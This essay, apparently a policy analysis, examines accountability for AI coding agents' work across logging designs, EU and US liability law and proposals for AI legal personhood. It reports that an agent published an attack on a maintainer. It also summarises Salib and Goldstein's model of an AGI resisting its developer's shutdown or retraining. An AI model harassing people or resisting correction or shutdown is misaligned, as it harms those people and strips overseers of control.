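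A company that learned a certain model or tool was faulty could also search in the other direction, listing the sessions that had used it and checking the resulting commits. This search could miss sessions that used a faulty model, because the design makes naming the model optional and requires only the name and version of the program that runs it.

### Who the owner and reviewers are

Every statement must have an owner, described as the accountable user. This is the closest the design comes to naming someone who will answer for the work later. Reviewers are optional unless a developer works alongside the agent, and in Kainan and Hershman's example of that case the same developer is both owner and reviewer, as Okafor is above. When an agent works alone, the owner is the identity it runs under, and the statement can leave out reviewers. A company that wants a human to review everything has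 to set up its own check to block statements without reviewers.

The owner doesn't have to be a person either. In the examples for automated code review and customer support, the owner is a shared team address. A shared address may last longer than an employee's, which could help in 2029. But it also lets a company name an owner without making any particular person feel responsible.

The design therefore can't make a careless operator accountable. MJ Rathbun's operator could have entered a pseudonymous email address in the owner field, let the agent run unsupervised and still produced a complete set of records. If the operator had shared the logs, Shambaugh would have learned much more about how the attack happened, but he still wouldn't have learned the operator's name.

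### What the signature proves

A valid signature proves that an authorised signer produced the statement and that nobody has changed it since. Because the statement contains the digests of the logs, the maintainers can also tell whether a log they receive is the original.

The signature doesn't prove that the statement is true or complete. If Okafor had tried a different approach in another program the recording software didn't cover, that session would be missing. If he had listed himself as a reviewer without reading the code, the signature would still be valid. Kainan and Hershman acknowledge these limits and say that organisations have to be able to trust the software that captures the sessions.

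The signature also can't stop Ferryline from deleting a log, or the whole record, by accident or because the log was embarrassing. If Ferryline deleted only the log, the statement would still show that a session had taken place and that Okafor was the owner. Anyone who had kept a copy of the log could prove it was genuine by comparing digests. But if no copy survived, nobody could reconstruct the agent's reasons from the digest.

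There is no evidence yet of how well this works. Kainan and Hershman describe the parts of the system but report no results from its use, and their sample records don't come from real projects. Their employer, JFrog, sells software for storing and managing code packages, and their example stores its logs at a JFrog address. The signing format is an open standard that other companies could use, so the design doesn't depend on JFrog. Still, someone without a product to sell should test whether people can answer old questions faster with these records, and whether the answers are worth the storage.

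The design also fits a company's own code better than an open-source project. Ferryline would have the logs, but the date library would have only the commit. The library's maintainer might not know the logs existed, and Ferryline would have no obvious reason to show them to her. The link to the commit could also break, because maintainers often combine or rearrange a contributor's commits before merging them, which gives the commits new numbers. Kainan and Hershman recommend making the record only when the commit reaches the main version of the code, but by then Moreau would control the patch, not Ferryline.

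### Privacy

A complete session log can contain sensitive information as well as the reasons for a patch. Okafor might have pasted in a customer's error report with names and addresses, or described a security problem that his company hadn't fixed. Anyone who broke into the log store would find all of this in one place. For customer support, Kainan and Hershman let companies leave out the logs if they contain another company's product secrets.

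A project could ask for less by letting the contributor publish the signed statement, keep the logs private, and promise to show the relevant part of them if a serious question came up. The maintainers would know that the logs existed and could detect changes to them. But they would depend on the contributor to cooperate just when doing so might expose the contributor to blame.

Operators may also have good reasons to hide their names. Many people contribute to open source under pseudonyms, some to avoid harassment or trouble with an employer. Shambaugh found clues to the location of MJ Rathbun's operator but didn't publish them, because he thought a witch hunt would do no good. AULA would keep the responsible person's name in a protected record and out of its public entries, but other parties could still check that somebody was responsible for an agent.

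This seems a reasonable compromise, like a number plate that lets the police find a driver without letting every passer-by do so. It requires rules about who may see the name and for what reason. A court could obviously ask for it, but it is less clear whether the date library's maintainer could if she only wanted to know why a cache has no expiry date. The registry might do better to forward her question without naming the recipient.

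### False names

Identifiers and records lead to the wrong person if someone enters a false name or steals an account. In the Fedora case, the trail led to a man who said he was a victim. If the agent's patches had come with process records naming him as the owner, those records might have made him look more guilty. A project could reduce this risk by accepting only signatures from keys it had already linked to a contributor. A thief would then need the key as well as the password.

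Registration can reveal little about who is posting. In early 2026, readers of Moltbook, a social network for agents, couldn't rely on registered accounts to tell a person from an agent. Anyone with the right key could post as any registered agent, and one person could control hundreds of agents undetected. Shambaugh cites an early Tsinghua University study estimating that humans posing as agents were behind 54% of the activity.

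Stronger identity checks would stop some of this, but determined criminals could still use stolen documents or a shell company. Traceability is more likely to work on careless operators than on those who plan to do harm. If Shambaugh's favoured explanation is correct, the attack on him came from neglect, and an operator who expected to be found might at least have read what the agent was publishing. However, the same operator had deliberately kept any one provider from seeing everything the agent was doing, so they might not have registered honestly either.

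### Reputations built by automated contributions

If a project can't find out who is behind an agent, it may judge the account by its past work. But agents like "Kai Gritun" can build up a list of merged patches within a couple of weeks, so such a list no longer suggests that a person has spent months learning how a project works. Maintainers who exempt accounts from limits because of their merged patches could be rewarding agents for accumulating them quickly.

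Agent identifiers could make the problem worse if maintainers treated a verified name as proof of reliability. An operator could build an agent's reputation with careful small fixes, then switch to a cheaper model, change its instructions or sell the account, without changing the agent's name or record. AULA's credentials would show how firmly the model behind an agent is fixed, so a project could require more certainty about the model for risky changes. This would help against an unannounced change of model, but not against an operator who had planned from the start to misuse the agent's reputation.

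Projects would do better to attach reputation to the operator. Someone who runs fifty agents would then have one record, and couldn't escape a bad record by starting another agent. They could still set up a new company or borrow a friend's name, though that takes more effort than opening an account.

Projects could also judge an operator by how often they have come back to fix their earlier patches, instead of by how many they got merged. That record would take years to build, since faults take time to appear. An operator could have an agent do the fixing too, but the project would still get its repairs.

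### Records that don't last until 2029

Long-term accountability requires keeping records until the work's hidden faults are found. Companies have reasons to delete them sooner, because logs cost money to store, may contain personal data and could help an opponent in court. The European Union's AI Act will require companies to keep logs from high-risk systems for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. These duties start to apply in December 2027, and Kainan and Hershman point out that they don't automatically cover a tool used to develop another product. If Ferryline had voluntarily kept its logs for six months, it would have deleted them in June 2027, more than two years before the clocks exposed the fault.

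Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, comes closer to covering the right length of time. From December 2027, makers of software and connected devices will have to list the components in their products and deal with security flaws throughout the support period. The Act doesn't require them to keep session logs, and a wrong time-zone rule may not count as a security flaw.

The storage has to last as well. If Ferryline switched suppliers or the supplier closed the service, the addresses in the statement would stop working. Even someone who had saved the files would need to know which signing keys Ferryline trusted in 2026. A registry run by a government or a non-profit archive could keep these records longer than a vendor with a yearly contract, but somebody would have to pay for it, and open-source volunteers are unlikely to.

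A project can protect itself more simply by asking for the important reasons in the commit message. Everyone who copies the library's full history gets the commit messages, so the reasons would survive the loss of Ferryline, its log store and even GitHub. An agent could draft the text from its own session, and Okafor could check it while he still remembered what he had asked for. A note there about the missing expiry date would answer the maintainer's question without a registry, but only if someone had thought to write it, whereas a full log might contain the answer even if no one had.

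## The view that operators and providers should pay for later harm

A registry might lead the date library's maintainers to the company that ran the agent, but it wouldn't oblige that company to pay, whereas liability law could. Companies can hold money, appear in court and buy insurance, and they still owe their debts after everyone who worked on a project has left. A court can also order a company to pay without finding out why the agent left out the expiry date. Operators and providers earn money from agents, and the prospect of paying for failures gives them a reason to test the work before releasing it.

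The law can make someone pay for harm on several grounds. Under negligence, a party pays if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, it pays even if it was careful, although someone harmed by a product usually still has to show that it was defective. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for harm that an employee wrongfully causes at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong.

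If Daniel Okafor carelessly approved the cache as part of his job, Ferryline could be vicariously liable for his negligence. The law doesn't treat software as capable of negligence, so Ferryline couldn't be vicariously liable for the agent. A claimant would have to identify a negligent person or company, or rely on strict liability.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system alleged to have caused harm from arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (CalMatters, *AB 316*, 2025). The law covers both providers and operators. If Scott Shambaugh sued MJ Rathbun's operator in California, the operator couldn't avoid liability just by saying that the agent had acted alone.

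Defendants keep all their other defences, and can still offer evidence that the AI didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. MJ Rathbun's operator might say that nobody would expect an agent sent to fix scientific software to publish an attack on a maintainer, though that argument gets weaker as more agents do such things.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an earlier draft of the bill, *AB 316* (2025), records that the industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that courts might refuse to hear any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. Legislators added the list of remaining defences in September 2025, and both houses then passed the bill without a vote against it.

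AB 316 changes less than it may seem to. Legislative staff described it as largely pre-emptive, because no court had yet tested the defense it bars. In their example, a company sells navigation software for self-driving cars without testing it properly around road closures, and a car accelerates at a closure and hits a pedestrian. AB 316 stops the company from arguing that the car's "decision" to accelerate was an independent cause, but the pedestrian still has to prove that the company's design or testing fell short. The payroll firm would likewise have to prove that somebody was careless about the cache, which is hard if nobody recorded why it has no expiry date.

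### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, relies on strict liability instead. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and software counts as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.

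The directive's introductory notes, which Lexaris reproduces, treat AI providers as manufacturers and cover software that runs in the cloud. They classify "mere source code" as information, not a product. Courts will have to decide what this means for libraries distributed as source code.

An injured person who shows that their claim is plausible can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the claimant shows that this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can then try to prove otherwise. A company that has deleted its agent's logs cannot disclose them, but it also has less evidence to defend itself with.

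People have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. Their right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, and DataGuidance, a legal research service, notes that a software update or an AI system's continued learning can count as one. An ordinary bug fix probably wouldn't. A company that kept its logs only for the AI Act's six-month minimum could lawfully delete them more than nine years before the last possible claim.

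Manufacturers can usually escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they sold the product. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software, or from a missing update needed for safety, while the product is still under their control. Control includes being able to send updates. A company that stops updating its software in 2028 therefore can't defend itself by showing that the software worked when it was sold. The directive doesn't require manufacturers to supply updates, though the Cyber Resilience Act does for security flaws, but it can make them pay for harm caused by failing to supply them.

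None of this would help the payroll firm much. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which probably includes the volunteers' date library. It also compensates only individuals, not companies, and covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and loss of data that isn't used for work, along with the costs that follow from them. Wrong wages wouldn't be covered because they are a purely financial loss.

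The payroll firm could sue Ferryline for negligence, but courts in many countries are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses to someone who had no contract with the defendant. The firm's own clients do have a contract with it, so the firm would probably have to bear the loss itself.

The exemption protects only the volunteers. If a company builds a free library into a product it sells, and the library makes that product dangerous, the company is liable as the manufacturer and may have nobody to recover the damages from.

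The lack of cover for financial losses matters even more for agents that spend money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes the client bear its AI agent's losses. *Agents IA* also notes that the directive makes a company that sells an agent under its own brand strictly liable for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses.

### How many countries have adopted it

All 27 member states must pass national laws to implement the directive by 9 December 2026. As of August, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no visible progress. Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were on course to adopt their laws in the autumn, so the total may be higher now. Austria is late. Its government had consulted on a draft but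 had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally can't rely on the directive in a claim against a private company. They have to use the old national law until parliament implements the directive, and may have to argue that software counts as a product.

National versions of the directive will also differ. Under the directive, a manufacturer isn't liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Member states may drop this defence in some circumstances. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) lists nine countries that are keeping it, while Finland's draft leaves it out. A provider in Germany could argue that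 nobody in 2027 knew how to detect a certain kind of flaw in a model, but the same argument would fail in Finland.

### Rulings on chatbots and automated decisions

The best-known ruling on an AI system's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. In 2022 the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-price ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards, but he actually had to apply before flying. According to a BBC report quoted in the California committee's analysis, Air Canada refused to pay and argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument in 2024. It held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot, and awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars.

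The amount was small, and a small-claims tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts. But the case shows that a court can hold an operator liable without finding out why its AI system made a mistake. Air Canada was liable because it had let customers use the chatbot without making sure its answers were accurate.

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns a provider. Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software. He was turned down every time and sued Workday for race, age and disability discrimination. Workday replied that it wasn't the employer. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case continue because the employers might have made Workday their agent by delegating part of their hiring to it. "Agent" here has its legal meaning of someone who acts for another, and refers to the company, not its software. In May 2025 the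 judge also let other applicants over 40 join the age claim.

Those rulings allowed the case to go ahead but did not find that Workday had discriminated. Even so, a provider of automated decisions can't assume that only its customers will have to defend them. In both cases, though, the defendant was a large company that still existed and was easy to find, and neither involved work that failed years after an agent had finished it.

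### What the providers' contracts say

Providers have tried to use their terms of service to settle in advance who is responsible for later harm. In *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, Treude (2026) compared 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools, as they stood in February 2026. The providers generally pass on to users whatever rights they have in the generated code, and make users responsible for whether it is correct and lawful. OpenAI requires users to check output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate. GitHub makes Copilot's users responsible for ensuring that its suggestions don't break the law or infringe anyone's rights.

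The terms differ more in who pays when somebody sues. Anthropic's consumer terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid or $100, whichever is greater. The makers of Replit, Cursor and JetBrains AI require users to indemnify them, that is, to cover the makers' losses from certain claims. OpenAI indemnifies some business customers, but not if they turned off or ignored its safety features.

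Treude thinks these terms made sense when a developer closely supervised a tool that completed lines of code. They fit less well when an agent plans and carries out large changes by itself, because the user remains responsible for all the changes, however little of the work they saw. He suggests assigning responsibility separately for starting a task, approving the plan, making the change and merging it.

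Farrag and Saber took up this suggestion in *Where Accountability Lives* (August 2026). They compared the contract terms of seven providers with the documentation of four coding agents and with the controls that determine what an agent may do on a platform such as GitHub. They found that the contracts and the controls hardly refer to each other.

Cursor is the clearest example for supporters of this view. Its terms make the user responsible for evaluating any code it suggests. But Cursor also sells a feature that automatically approves pull requests whose risk is below a level the user chose in advance, and GitHub records each approval. The user is still responsible under the contract, but an investigator can't tell from the approval whether a person evaluated the code.

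GitHub's own agent has stricter limits. It can't approve or merge its own pull request, and the person who gave it the task can't approve the request either. GitHub also normally requires a person to click a button before automatic tests run on the agent's code. Farrag and Saber note that someone who clicks without reading passes the same check as someone who reads everything.

The study covered published documents, not what developers actually do. Its findings about missing information are fragile, since other readers refuted five of its eight claims that the documentation didn't cover something. Still, the missing record could matter in court. If someone accused Ferryline of negligence in 2029, it would want to show that a competent person had checked the cache, and a recorded approval wouldn't prove that.

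These contracts also bind only the people who accepted them. The payroll firm never agreed to a provider's terms, so a $100 limit wouldn't apply to its claim. The EU directive goes further and bars companies from using any contract to limit what they owe an injured person. The terms matter most when an operator that has paid compensation tries to recover some of it from the provider.

### A booking system that fails in 2031

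This invented case shows how the rules could work once the operator no longer exists. In March 2027 a three-person company in Vilnius sells a booking system to a chain of eye clinics. A coding agent wrote nearly all of it and stored patient numbers in a field that can't hold anything above 32,767. Nobody noticed, because the clinics had only 9,000 patients. The company closes in 2029.

In May 2031 the clinics register patient number 32,768. From then on, the system silently drops appointments for new patients. One of them, a woman with glaucoma, never gets a reminder for an urgent check-up and loses part of her sight. In September she learns what went wrong and who made the system. Lithuania has adopted the directive, so she may have several parties to sue:

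| Possible defendant | Ground for the claim | Last date to sue |
|---|---|---|
| The closed company | Strict liability as manufacturer | September 2034 |
| The coding agent's provider | Strict liability, if the agent or its code counts as a defective product or component | September 2034 |
| A firm that substantially rebuilt the system in 2030 | Strict liability as manufacturer of the new version | September 2034 |
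| The clinics | Negligence in her care | Depends on national law |

She must sue within three years of learning the facts. The ten-year limit, which ends in March 2037, would shorten that period only if she found out much later. If she had discovered the cause in 2036, she would have had months to sue instead of three years. For a rebuilt system, the ten-year limit would run until 2040.

Her strongest legal claim is against the closed company, but it may be worth nothing. The company's insurance might help, but professional liability policies commonly cover only claims made while the policy is in force. A company that closed in 2029 and stopped paying its premiums would have no cover in 2031 unless it had bought an extension for later claims, which a firm running out of money has little reason to do.

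The provider probably has money, but her claim against it is uncertain. The directive makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable if the component is part of the product. The coding agent wrote the booking system's code and its session ended, but it was never part of the system. She could argue that the provider effectively manufactured the faulty code, or that the agent was itself a defective product. The provider would reply that it sold a general tool, that the Vilnius company chose what to build and tested it, and that the agent's code is only source code. No court has settled this. Her claim would be much stronger if the system had used the provider's model to take bookings, because the model would then have been a component of the product.

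The firm that rebuilt the system would be liable only if it had made a substantial change. Even then, it could avoid liability by showing that the fault was in a part it hadn't changed. This gives whoever takes over abandoned code a reason to leave the old parts alone, even if they need fixing.

Her strongest claim may be against the clinics. They still exist, they owed her proper care, and their staff might have noticed that new patients had stopped turning up. If the clinics commissioned the system themselves, they might also be strictly liable as its manufacturer, because the directive's definition includes anyone who "has a product designed or manufactured".

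A reseller would probably not be liable. The directive makes a distributor liable if nobody can identify a manufacturer or importer in the EU and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month. Here the reseller could name the company in Vilnius, which would be enough even if that company no longer existed.

The clinics would also lose income while they repaired the damage, but they can't claim that income under the directive. They would have to rely on their contract with a company that has closed.

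In California, the patient would more likely have to prove negligence, since US courts disagree about when software counts as a product. AB 316 would stop any defendant from blaming the agent. If the company had dissolved, state law would still let the patient sue it and collect from its remaining assets and insurance. The patient could also recover from its former shareholders, up to the amount each received when it closed. Recovery from shareholders is allowed for no more than four years after dissolution, which means until 2033 at the latest for a company that dissolved in 2029.

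If a liable company is insolvent or no longer exists, the EU directive allows but doesn't require member states to compensate victims through a national scheme, preferably without using public revenue. Many countries already have a fund like this for people injured by uninsured drivers, and motor insurers contribute to it. Providers could finance a similar one for software through a small charge on each customer, so that a victim's compensation wouldn't depend on whether a three-person company had kept up its insurance.

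### Should careful companies have to pay?

The main argument for strict liability is that victims can't prove carelessness they can't see. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, says that the important decisions about design, training and safety are made inside a few companies and hidden from outsiders.

The argument is stronger for work by agents that don't persist. To prove negligence, the patient would have to show what somebody should have done in 2027, but the agent's session is over, the log is probably gone, and the three developers have other jobs. She needs only the software to prove a defect, and an expert can still test it in 2031.

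The institute's proposal is narrower than its argument, since it would apply strict liability only to the most powerful AI systems, and only if they cause catastrophic harm. It would not cover the booking system or the date library.

Opponents object that strict liability makes careful companies pay as well as careless ones. A provider can't foresee everything that millions of customers will build, and one fault that nobody could reasonably have caught might ruin a small developer. Some companies would raise prices or stop offering their products. Opponents argue that liability for negligence already gives companies a reason to take every precaution worth taking. But that is true only if courts can tell later which precautions a company took, and agent-built software often leaves poor evidence of that.

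The argument has divided the European Parliament. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, quotes a Green member who said that "if a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". The comparison works well for a finished product like the booking system but less well for a coding agent, because a charger has one purpose that its maker can test for.

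The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove in court, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps the withdrawal left and argues for a new attempt. Fault rules could cover losses that the Product Liability Directive leaves out, such as those of the payroll firm and the clinics, but only where national law already allows claims for them.

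Strict liability and negligence differ less than their names suggest. Under the Product Liability Directive, which is strict, a manufacturer can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, and courts judge a product's safety partly by how people could be expected to use it. Courts ask similar questions about negligence. The important difference is who has to produce the evidence. A company that claims a defect was undiscoverable has to prove it, so the defence fails if the records have disappeared.

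### Provider or operator?

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, relays a Bloomberg report in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the best guarantee of safety is to make creators liable for what they build. But legal experts told Bloomberg that existing law may not make them liable. The main federal hacking law requires intent, which is hard to prove if an agent acted by itself, and courts have not settled whether to blame a model's builder or the business using it. Legal scholar Gabriel Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a person, "yet no one could be liable".

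Members of Congress have proposed different ways to divide the blame. None of these proposals is law:

- Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both operators and developers liable for hacking by agents, in civil and criminal cases, as Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, explains that the tests differ. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage. A developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack.
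- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make developers pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue them.
- The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from 2025, would let people sue both developers and the companies that deploy their systems. A summary, the US Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, says that a deployer could become liable by substantially modifying a system or deliberately misusing it.

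The Hawley–Murphy bill covers only hacking, so it wouldn't help the payroll firm or the patient. Trahan's draft comes closest to helping someone whose operator no longer exists, because it focuses on the party most likely to still be around.

There are good reasons to make providers pay. A provider can correct a fault in its model for every customer at once, whereas each operator sees only its own projects. It can also spread the cost of accidents across millions of users. If only operators were liable, a business could run its agents through a company with almost no assets and close that company when claims arrived.

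Operators, however, know what the work is for. The provider of a coding agent doesn't know whether a patient number will end up in a school project or an eye clinic. The Vilnius company did know, and could have tested the system with 50,000 invented patients in an afternoon. If the provider had to pay for everything, operators would have less reason to run such tests.

One solution is joint and several liability, which makes the operator and the provider each liable for the full amount and lets them divide it afterwards. The EU directive applies it when several companies are liable for the same damage, and a model bill for US states, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would apply it to companies throughout the AI supply chain. If one company has dissolved, the victim can collect everything from another. The institute also complains that developers use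 contracts to push liability onto smaller firms that can hardly test or fix the underlying model. Joint liability wouldn't end such contracts, but the victim would no longer bear the loss when a smaller firm couldn't pay.

The drawback is that a provider may have to pay for the carelessness of an operator that no longer exists. Providers would probably respond by charging more for risky uses or by asking business customers for proof of insurance, including cover for claims made after the customer closes. A large company could easily accept these conditions, but a student who uses an agent to fix a free software library could not, so any such rule would need an exemption like the EU's for non-commercial open source. People who rely on that library would then still have nobody to claim from.

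## The view that the agent itself could answer

When the operator has closed and the provider isn't liable, the agent is the only other participant in the work. Holding it accountable would have some precedent, since companies have no mind or body either, yet count as legal persons with their own rights and duties. Liebman points out in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) that ships and municipalities are legal persons too.

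The eye clinics' booking system shows why someone might want the agent itself to be answerable. The company in Vilnius that sold the system closed two years before the fault caused a patient to lose part of her sight. If the law had let the coding agent own money, made the company pay part of each fee into the agent's account, and protected that account from the company's creditors, the patient could have sued the agent for the money in 2031. Such an agent could help the date library too. It would not leave for another job, and in 2029 it could look up its notes on the cache, tell the maintainer why there was no expiry date, and write the fix.

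### What an agent would need

A company can answer for old work because it meets four conditions, and a typical coding agent in 2026 falls short on all of them:

| Condition | How a company meets it | A typical coding agent in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An identity that survives change | An entry in a register, which stays the same when staff leave | A product name that many users' agents share |
| Memory or records of its acts | Files, emails and employees | Notes and transcripts in the operator's account, if anyone keeps them |
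| Assets that a court can take | Bank accounts, property and insurance | None |
| A reason to care about sanctions | Owners and managers who would lose by them | None that anyone has demonstrated |

The last condition is the hardest to meet. A company feels nothing when it pays a fine, but its owners lose money and its managers may lose their jobs, so they try to avoid fines. An agent without an owner would itself have to respond to the threat of a penalty.

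Existing law is an obstacle to the third condition. Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026) summarises Adrian McCullagh's study of British, Australian and US law. He concludes that AI systems can't hold property or bear responsibility in their own right, because they aren't legal persons. In his view, "AI agent" is only a technical label, since an agent in the legal sense must be able to consent.

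### Two proposals for changing the law

In February 2017 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution that asked the European Commission to consider a new legal status for robots, under which the most sophisticated ones might eventually become "electronic persons" that have to make good any damage they cause. The Parliament reasoned that as robots become more autonomous, it makes less sense to treat them as simple tools of their manufacturer, owner or user, and ordinary liability rules may not fit them as well. The EU has not created this status, and its new Product Liability Directive puts the duty to pay on manufacturers and other companies.

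In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein want instead to prevent a catastrophic conflict between humans and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Under today's law, such a system would be its developer's property. The developer would want to switch off or retrain the system if its goals differed even partly from the developer's, and the system would have a reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither attacked.

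They argue that the law can't solve this just by imposing duties on the system and threatening to punish it, because the system already expects someone to switch it off. Suppose a system values staying in operation at W, and there is a probability q that someone will switch it off however it behaves. The most it can lose by being switched off for misconduct is then (1 − q) × W. If q is 0.9, the threat has a tenth of the force it would have against a system that expected to continue. For an agent that ends with its session, q is 1 and the threat has no force.

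Salib and Goldstein would therefore give AGIs some of the rights companies have: to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. Humans and AIs could then make many ordinary trades, such as computing power for a cancer cure. No court could enforce a contract between them not to destroy each other, since nobody would be left to sue. But each small trade would leave both sides better off, and the prospect of many more would make peace worth more than an attack. They think a right not to be switched off would do much less on its own to keep the peace, partly because humans couldn't credibly promise to keep honouring it as AI became more capable.

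Salib and Goldstein also see these rights as a precondition for imposing enforceable duties on AGIs. An agent that owns property and expects to go on trading has something a court could take, so it could be held accountable for old work. But it would also need goals that reach years ahead. An agent whose only task is to speed up date conversion has no use for savings in 2029. Someone would have to build agents that want things for themselves over long periods. Salib and Goldstein wrote their article because of the risks of building such agents, and those risks are large compared with the benefit of getting an old cache explained.

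### Legal persons that nobody can hold to account

Critics of electronic persons replied that a legal person can owe a debt that nobody can collect. In the 1980s a group of states used the International Tin Council, which had its own legal personality, to support the price of tin. When the price collapsed, the council couldn't pay its debts. Its creditors sued the member states and lost, because their contracts were with the council. The United Nations has money, but there is no reliable procedure for suing it.

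Once its account was empty, an agent could be left with debts it couldn't pay, as the Tin Council was. Courts can punish people who can't pay in other ways, including prison in some cases, but these have no obvious equivalent for an agent. Judges can make a company's owners pay its debts, but they rarely do, and a fully independent agent might have no owner.

Owners could also exploit the arrangement. Claudio Zucca points out that AI entities cost almost nothing to create (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026). An operator that would otherwise have a million euros at risk could split the work among 200 agents with 5,000 euros each, and a victim of one agent could then claim only 5,000. Zucca argues that minimum capital rules for each entity lose their force for this reason. He adds that many entities may run on the same model, so one defect could cause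 harm across all of them at once. Such harm would be harder to insure, because insurance works best when accidents are independent.

*Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a bill from Argentina's government that comes close to this view. It would let "non-human corporations" run by AI agents or robots sign contracts and hold assets without human shareholders. Even the most autonomous kind would need a human representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. Senator Daniel Bensusán objected that nobody would answer for harm caused by some of these companies, according to *Bensusán cuestionó sociedades de IA* (La Arena, 2026).

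In August the government backed down and agreed to require AI companies to name a responsible person, as iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reported. The experts in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) still saw the bill as a plan for impunity in late September. When work fails years later, accountability depends largely on whether the company must replace a responsible person who leaves or dies. A promoter liable only for obligations at the company's formation would be little help to someone harmed four years later.

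### State laws against AI personhood

Some US states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022 and Utah in 2024, in laws that also cover animals and nature. According to Liebman, the sponsor of Idaho's law warned of orangutans with legal rights and trees that own themselves. In April 2026 Tennessee excluded AI, algorithms, software and machines from its legal definition of a person, according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine states that have passed or considered laws against AI personhood, moral status or consciousness. That count includes North Dakota, but Liebman notes that legislators there removed the ban before passing the bill.

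Accountability is part of the motive for banning AI personhood. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a ban by 94 votes to 2 in March. *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (Kiowa County Press) reports that the bill's sponsor wanted to stop companies from blaming a self-driving car's crash on the technology. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) describes a proposal that would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability.

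These bans leave responsibility with people and companies, but they don't settle which of them should pay, and they don't help anyone collect from an operator that has closed. Companies also remain legal persons, so an AI system might gain many of the powers of personhood by running one. Liebman cites Linda Halsey, a legal scholar who wants Idaho to repeal its ban on AI personhood because it conflicts with the status of companies that operate through AI. The Regulatory Review objects that none of the laws expires or requires a scientific review, so legislators never have to revisit the question as AI changes. It suggests that legislators should have to renew a ban after ten years to keep it, which would preserve today's rule while agents still lack the four conditions.

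### Whether it would still be the same agent

Even if a state let agents own money and answer for their work, the date library's maintainer would still have to show that the agent she found in 2029 was the one that wrote the cache. A registration scheme could give an agent the kind of continuity a company has, but somebody would have to decide which changes would make it a different agent.

If an operator replaced an agent's model but kept the agent's name, notes and money, there would be a good case for letting victims claim the money. Punishing the new model for the old one's choice would make less sense. The threat of punishment might still make the operator choose updates more carefully, but then the operator would be the one responding to the sanction.

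Copying is a harder problem. If the operator made a thousand copies after the agent wrote the cache, every copy could have the same notes and an equal claim to be the author. The law would have to specify whether all the copies owed the debt, or whether the agent could move its money to one copy and leave the debt with another. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that the swarm-like nature of the most advanced systems makes them increasingly unsuited to personhood, even if they were conscious. They recommend keeping AI under human control.

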